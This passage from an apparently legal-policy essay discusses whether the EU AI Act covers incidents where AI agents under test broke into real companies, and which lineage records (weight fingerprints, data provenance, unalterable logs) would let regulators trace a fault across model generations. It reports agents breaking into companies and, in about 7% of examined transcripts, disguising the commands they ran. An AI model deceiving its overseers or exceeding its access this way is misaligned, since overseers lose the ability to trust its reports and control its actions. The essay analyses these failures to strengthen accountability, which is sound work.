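Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers these incidents, as Constantin (2026) notes in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a company puts a model on the market, but people familiar with the inquiry told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

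The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", so the Commission might argue that it does not apply here because the agents reached real companies. That argument looks weak, because the Act's definition describes a deliberate trial of a system outside the laboratory, and both developers had intended to keep their tests away from the companies their models broke into. The Commission would have a better case if a model was already on the market or later reached it, but OpenAI did not intend to release the research model that it mainly blames for the Hugging Face breach.

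The answer would also help to decide whether the Commission could fine K over Model 2 while it was still under development, or only after K sold something Model 2 had built.

### Records that connect the generations

Suppose the FDA or a European regulator learns that Model 3 has corrupted patient records. The regulator would need to trace the fault back to its source and then forward to every other product that might have it. The table shows which records K would need for this.

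| Record | What an investigator could learn from it | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| A fingerprint of each model's weights | Exactly which version the hospital was running | K and the hospital may test the wrong version |
| A list of which model did each job | Whether Model 1 or Model 2 wrote the code, generated the data or ran the tests | Nobody can tell which model to investigate |
| The training data and grades, with their source | Whether the fault was in the material Model 3 learned from | K can't repeat the training to find the cause |
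| The code, settings and saved intermediate versions | When the fault first appeared | Every stage of development remains suspect |
| The test results and approvals | What K's staff knew when they released the model | Courts have to rely on people's memories |
| A list of customers and copies | Who needs the repair | The recall misses some users |

The fingerprint is a short code that a computer calculates from the weights. If even one weight changes, the code changes, so an inspector can check whether a hospital is running the version K claims to have supplied.

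Suppose Model 2 built five products for K, including Model 3, and Model 3 turns out to have a dangerous fault. If records show that the fault came from training data used only for Model 3, K can recall that product and leave the other four in use. If the fault was already in Model 2, K should suspend all five. If there are no records, K must decide whether to recall the other four without knowing whether they share the fault.

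The training data is especially valuable because K can use it in experiments. Suppose K stored the data in 1,024 batches and one of them caused the fault. K could retrain the model on half the batches, see whether the fault appeared, and keep halving the suspect group. It would find the batch in ten runs. This would not work for a trait like the love of owls, which might be spread across all the batches. But if the fault appeared whichever half K used, K would have good reason to suspect the model that wrote the data.

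K could not recover discarded data by asking Model 2 to write it again, because models normally produce somewhat different text each time. K might also have changed or deleted Model 2 by then. The unalterable logs that Kahana recommends would at least preserve what K recorded.

Logs can still be wrong from the start. Moody recounts that in about 7% of the transcripts METR examined from the Hugging Face incident, agents had disguised which command they were running. K should therefore keep a record of what its computers actually did that is separate from Model 1's account and that Model 1 cannot edit.

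Existing law requires only some of this. The AI Act makes developers of general-purpose models document how they trained a model and where its data came from. For Model 3, its developer should record that Model 2 generated the data, but does not have to explain how K made Model 2.

A company may even benefit under liability law from keeping poor records. EU courts can presume that a product is defective when a company withholds evidence, but only if the company has that evidence. American courts can penalise a company for destroying evidence once it expects a lawsuit, but usually not for failing to create it. If K never recorded which model wrote the training data, it would have less to hand over to the patients. A law requiring lineage records for every model a company uses to build another, including those it never releases, would remove that advantage.
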